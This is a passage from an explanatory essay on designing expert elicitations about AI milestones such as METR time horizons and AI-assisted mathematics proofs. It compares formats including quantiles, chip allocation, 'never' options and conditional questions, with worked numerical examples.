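The same tournament participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Making every technology forecast more optimistic to correct for the errors about AI would have made these forecasts worse. When forecasters can't tell in advance whether a technology will advance faster or slower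 than expected, widening their distributions is the only correction that helps in both cases.

Researchers need each forecaster's quantiles to measure whether individual distributions are too narrow, but most published comparisons give only the group's median. The panel collects quartiles, so its organisers will be able to count how often the actual outcome falls between them.

A forecast's median can be hard to judge even when it appears accurate. Cotra, who finished third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, forecast time horizons in January 2026, then came to doubt that forecast in March and revised it. The January median turned out close to METR's November figure, which makes the revision look excessive, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then. Models might have scored higher on the old tasks, so the revision may have been right.

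### A mathematics prize, 14 years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers that 277 experts on the panel gave in August and September 2025. The experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Only one of these seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, had been solved. The median expert gave 60%. A quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

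Fourteen months later, in November 2026, there was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. In October, OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that settles half of another, the Yang–Mills problem. The other half was still open, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

A 60% forecast that an event will happen by 2040 allows for it to happen early. If the chance is the same every year, the forecast implies about a 7% chance within the first 14 months. The figure is about 12% for an expert who said 81%, and 3% for one who said 30%. The early proof is therefore about four times as likely on the optimist's view as on the sceptic's. That is a good reason to give the optimists more credit, but it falls well short of showing that they were better forecasters. Experts who expected most of the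 progress in the 2030s would have given lower figures for 2026, and the news should surprise them more.

Nobody can tell how many experts thought that, because the question named a single date. Asking for the chance by 2027 and 2030 as well would have taken each panelist another minute. Metaculus asks for a whole distribution in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). In mid-2026, the question's 17 forecasters together gave a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. Metaculus counts a solution only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the result, so a proof that counts for the panel's question may not count for Metaculus's.

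## Designing an elicitation about an AI milestone

The hypothetical expert introduced at the start sees an even chance that AI time horizons will reach one working month, or 167 hours, within a year of 1 December 2026. Suppose a facilitator has an afternoon to explore the beliefs behind that answer. The facilitator should first define the milestone, because people use "time horizon" to mean several things.

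Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold increase takes a year and a half. Two experts who agree about AI could therefore give dates that far apart if one was thinking of METR's tasks and the other of office work.

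The facilitator should specify METR's 50% horizon for public models and say which figure counts, such as the central estimate or the lower end of the confidence interval. METR's estimate for one model in February 2026 was about 12 hours, but Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the interval kept those proportions, requiring its lower end, rather than the central estimate, to pass 167 hours would delay the milestone by about four months at the current pace.

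"Month" needs a definition too. Cotra points out that people can usually split a month-long software project into pieces and work on them in parallel, and a colleague has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a month is a much easier milestone than one that takes a large team a month. If the expert keeps answering with examples from their own company, they probably haven't taken in the definition.

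### A date, a level or both

The facilitator can fix the level and ask for the date, or fix the date and ask for the level. If the question is about the longest horizon METR has ever reported, the record can only rise, and the two questions describe the same event. Let $T$ be the date when the record reaches 167 hours and $L_t$ the record on date $t$. Then

$$P(T \le t) = P(L_t \ge 167)$$

An expert who sees a 50% chance of reaching 167 hours by 1 December 2027 must also give 167 hours as the median record on that day. The same expert saw a 25% chance of reaching it within eight months, by 1 August 2027, so 167 hours must be the 75% quantile for that day. Each answer about dates fixes only one point of the distribution of record levels on one day. For example, a median of 167 hours is compatible with a range of 100 to 300 hours or of 40 to 700.

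Asking for the date first makes sense because the only number in that question is the threshold. The level question is then a check on the date, and can expose a conflict like the one in the panel's forecasts of the 80% horizon. The equation also fails if the measure can decrease, as it could if the question is about the best model on sale and a company withdraws that model.

A question about the growth rate protects against changes in how METR calculates the level of the time horizon. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. At the current pace, that would bring the milestone forward by one to two months without any change in AI, but it would hardly affect the doubling time. The expert's median implies one doubling every 4.6 months, slower than METR's 3.6. The facilitator should point this out and ask why the expert expects a slowdown.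 An expert who is surprised probably chose the date because it sounded right.

### Leaving room for "never"

Some experts doubt that a milestone will ever arrive, and they can't say so on a form that accepts only dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, asking by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions. Respondents could choose a year up to 5000 or tick "never". Two people ticked "never" for the 10% question, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%.

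Anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance has no 90% date and can only answer correctly by ticking "never", so those 28 people didn't necessarily think such machines were impossible. Müller and Bostrom left the ticks out of their averages and got a median of 2075 for the 90% question. If they had counted "never" as later than any year, the median would have been the 60th percentile of the years people gave. For the 50% question, it would have been about the 52nd percentile, so the omission matters mainly in the tail.

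Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers about when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel from its own point of view. Some respondents gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance but had no "never" option. When asked separately for the chance that it would never happen, at least half of the researchers said 10% or more, and at least a quarter said 50% or more. So many of them had no 90% date to give, and some had no 50% date.

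The people who had to name a 90% date gave a median of 2100, but those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave a median chance of only 70% by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made the first group's forecasts earlier and less reliable. The middle of the distribution seems to have been less affected. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats' median dates, whereas in Grace and colleagues' survey the formats gave 17 and 34 years.

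The solution is to split the question, much as the panel's question about AGI did, by asking first for the chance of "never" and then for the dates if the milestone does arrive. Suppose the robotics expert gives a 10% chance that no robot will ever rewire a house unaided and, if one ever will, describes the arrival time by the lognormal with a median of 5 years and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.786. Multiplying the lognormal's probabilities by 0.9 gives the expert's overall probabilities of arrival.

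| Chance that the robot has arrived | Years, if it arrives at all | Years, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| 85% | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| 90% | 13.7 | No such date |

An expert who gives a 10% chance to "never" has to make up a date if the form requires an overall 90% date. Suppose they enter 40 years, along with honest answers of 1.9 years for 10% and 5.6 years for 50%, and the analyst fits a lognormal by averaging the two standard deviations that these answers imply. The fitted curve gives less than a 1% chance of waiting more than a century, despite the expert's 10% for "never". It also gives a 7% chance that the robot arrives within a year, though the expert believes the chance is 2%, because widening a lognormal to reach a late date also puts more probability on early dates. A year such as 9999 in the answers is a clear sign that the form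 needed a "never" box.

For time horizons, the more likely problem is that METR stops publishing comparable figures before AI reaches the milestone. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The expert should give a separate probability for METR stopping, because a company planning for AI that can do a month's work will have to deal with that AI whether or not METR can measure it.

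### An axis for something that doubles

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Starting from 27 hours, the time horizon would reach 2,700 hours after two years at the faster pace, or 243 hours at the slower one. On a linear axis that runs to 2,700 hours, the slower path ends less than a tenth of the way up, so an expert could hardly draw the difference between a slowdown and a complete stall. On a logarithmic axis from 27 to 2,700 hours, the slower path ends almost halfway up.

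A logarithmic axis also fits the difficulty of the tasks reasonably well. Difficulty for AI rises roughly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, except in the easy stretch that Fithian found, from about 2 to 30 minutes. Beyond half an hour, equal distances on the axis therefore represent roughly equal steps in difficulty, although few of the tasks are long enough to show whether this holds at a month. An expert who extends the historical trend should give less weight to the years when AI was crossing the easy stretch.

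Bins for the level should follow the same scale, with the milestone as one of the boundaries. In the table, each boundary is twice the one before it, and the last column shows how the expert distributes 20 chips.

| Longest horizon on 1 December 2027 | Implied time per doubling | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Under 42 hours | Over 19 months | 1 |
| 42–84 hours | 7.4–19 months | 5 |
| 84–167 hours | 4.6–7.4 months | 8 |
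| 167–334 hours | 3.3–4.6 months | 4 |
| 334–668 hours | 2.6–3.3 months | 1 |
| Over 668 hours | Under 2.6 months | 1 |

There are three bins on each side of the milestone, so partition dependence shouldn't favour either side. The middle column shows the expert what pace each chip implies.

The question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* on the prediction-market site Manifold has half-month bins for doubling times between 3 and 7 months, with an open bin at each end. A half-month step changes growth much more when the doubling time is short. Going from 3.5 months to 3 raises yearly growth from 11-fold to 16-fold, while going from 7 months to 6.5 raises it only from 3.3-fold to 3.6-fold. In one snapshot of the market, the "under 3 months" bin held 18% of the probability, while the five bins between 4.5 and 7 months held 24% altogether. The "under 3 months" bin includes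 both a doubling time of 2.9 months, which is 18-fold yearly growth, and one of 1.5 months, which is 256-fold. A large share of the chips in an end bin is a sign that the bin needs splitting.

### Splitting the question by conditions

As with the possible ban on house-wiring robots, the facilitator can ask for a forecast under each condition and for the probability of each condition.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough example. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public read three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and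 physical tasks. Participants gave each scenario a probability and forecast how the American economy would perform, both unconditionally and under each scenario.

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for yearly economic growth up to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% under the rapid scenario. Weighted by a 14% probability, the extra 0.8 percentage points adds only about 0.1 points to an average over the scenarios, so the overall forecast barely reflects what the economists expect from very capable AI.

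The conditions also show where people disagree. For growth in the late 2040s, the AI experts' overall median was 3.0%, half a percentage point above the economists'. When both groups assumed rapid AI progress, the gap widened, with medians of 5.3% for the AI experts and 3.5% for the economists, so the difference does not come only from the AI experts expecting faster progress. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it will arrive.

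All this took participants an average of eight hours. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and offered them $100 an hour, but only 147 finished. The rapid scenario combines prize-worthy novels, household robots that fix plumbing and research that takes days instead of years, so someone who expected the research but not the robots had to judge which scenario matched best overall. The form also showed participants an earlier panel's average answers to a similar question, which may have anchored their own.

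With so many related questions, participants could contradict themselves. The researchers ran seven checks, most of which flagged answers that were odd but possible, such as an unemployment rate above 30%. One check was logical and required a person's overall median to fall within the range of their conditional medians. The researchers emailed experts and superforecasters whose answers failed any check, but told them to keep answers they meant. They then removed forecasts that still failed the logical check. Their chart of growth forecasts includes 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, who hadn't been emailed about their answers. Removing forecasts changed the medians little. For example, the economists' median forecast for growth up to 2030 under the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

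A session about one milestone needs only one or two conditions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends choosing conditions by how much the expert would learn from them. If $M$ is the milestone and $C$ the condition, the information is

$$I = H(P(M)) - P(C)\,H(P(M \mid C)) - P(\text{not } C)\,H(P(M \mid \text{not } C))$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when $p$ is 50%.

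Suppose the facilitator asks whether the record will reach 70 hours by 1 June 2027, and the expert gives this a 40% chance. The expert gives the milestone, a working month by December, a 75% chance if the record reaches 70 hours and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of the milestone is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 39%, and the condition provides 0.27 bits of information about it. If the expert gives a 5% chance to a war that disrupts the supply of chips, and thinks it would cut the chance of the milestone to 10%, that condition provides only 0.016 bits. The 70-hour condition is about 17 times as informative, even though a war sounds more important. The 70-hour question will also be answered within six months, after which the expert can update the forecast.

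Finding good conditions is hard, but AI may help. In a small test at a 2023 forecasting event, participants rated conditions written by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than conditions written by other participants.

If the expert gives nearly the same forecast with and without the condition, the facilitator should replace the condition. If the expert says that the answer depends on some other factor, the facilitator should probably use that factor as the condition.

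### When two formats disagree

The expert has now given three different probabilities of reaching 167 hours by 1 December 2027. The probability was 50% from the date question, 30% from the chips (six of the 20 lie above 167 hours), and 39% from the conditions.

It is useful to ask an expert both to give quantiles and to place chips in bins, because quantiles tend to be too close together, while bins tend to widen the distribution. Asking for the same three quantiles twice would mostly repeat the first error. If the expert follows the trend closely, a trajectory sketch can replace either format, but small differences between the sketch and the other format are meaningless because of the sketch's sampling error.

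The facilitator should show the expert all three figures and ask what was different about the questions, without proposing a compromise. Perhaps the expert got the date by extending the recent trend, but was worried when placing the chips that METR would run out of long tasks. That worry belongs in the separate probability that METR stops publishing comparable figures. After moving it there, the expert might settle on 40%, which means shifting two chips above 167 hours. If the spread on the logarithmic scale stays the same, the median date moves from 12 months to 14.

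The record should include the original answers, the final one and the reason for the change. No controlled test seems to have examined whether reconciled answers are more accurate, and Karger and colleagues' checks hardly changed the group medians. The better argument for reconciling is that the final distribution comes closer to what the expert believes. An expert who immediately picks 40% because it lies halfway between 50% and 30%, and can't give any other reason, hasn't reconciled the two answers. In that case, it is more honest to report a range of 30% to 50%.

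### Questions that resolve within a year

Forecasts for the next few months let the facilitator check the expert's calibration while the long-term forecast is still open. Like Cooke's seed questions, they should come from the expert's own field. Karger and colleagues included five short-term questions, but four were about ordinary economic statistics, such as the unemployment rate in March 2026. Good answers to those would be weak evidence of someone's understanding of AI.

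Accuracy on questions with known answers, even questions from the right field, doesn't show that someone's forecast decades ahead is reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various existential risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who were more worried about these risks were about as accurate as those who were less worried. This doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasts, since nobody yet knows who is right about 2100.

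People can easily read too much into accurate short-term forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the accurate benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, the forecasters' median date. But people with later dates did about equally well, so the results could just as easily support a later date.

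Short-term questions are most useful when people with different long-term views answer them differently. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling is still tenfold a year, so growth hadn't slowed by then. A facilitator could ask for the chance that the doubling time exceeds six months in the first half of 2027. Suppose someone who expects a slowdown says 60% and someone who doesn't says 15%. A doubling time above six months would then favour the first view by four to one, and a shorter one would favour the second by about two to one. Either result would be useful evidence about the next few years, but only weak evidence about which of them will be right about 2040.

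The facilitator should also ask the same expert the long-term question again after a year, with the same wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median forecast in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, and asks whether the researchers had learned from AI's progress or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The forecast wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, so they hadn't just kept it constant, but 24 years is within the habitual range. Repeating the question lets the facilitator compare the change in the expert's date with the short-term results. If progress was faster than the expert predicted and the long-term date still moved later, the expert should be able to explain why.

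### Choosing a format

In an hour with one expert, a facilitator can ask for the probability that the milestone never happens, elicit three quantiles, have the expert place chips, and ask one conditional question. If there are only ten minutes, it is better to ask for the probability of "never" and the probability of reaching the milestone by each of three well-spaced dates than to rush through quartiles. The times in the table are rough guides for one quantity.

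| Format | Time | Numeracy needed | Tails | Links between years | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile questions | About half an hour with practice and feedback | High, because many people misunderstand quartiles | Weak until the facilitator reads them back | None | A small group, or a survey whose software blocks crossed answers |
| Fixed-value questions | A few minutes | Percentages only | Good, if the analyst asks about distant dates | None | Hundreds, with different dates for different people |
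| Bin allocation | A few minutes, plus time to choose the bins | Low | Steps of 5% with 20 chips or 1% with 100 markers | None | Any number, with varied bins in a large group |
| Trajectory sketch | Longer, since ten curves give only a rough answer | Low, if the chart has thresholds labelled in words | Poor without a hundred or more curves | Full | A few people who follow the trend closely |
| Conditional questions | Ten minutes for one condition, hours for several scenarios | High | Good when a specific event would cause the delay | Partial, if the condition resolves early | A few people, or a paid panel |
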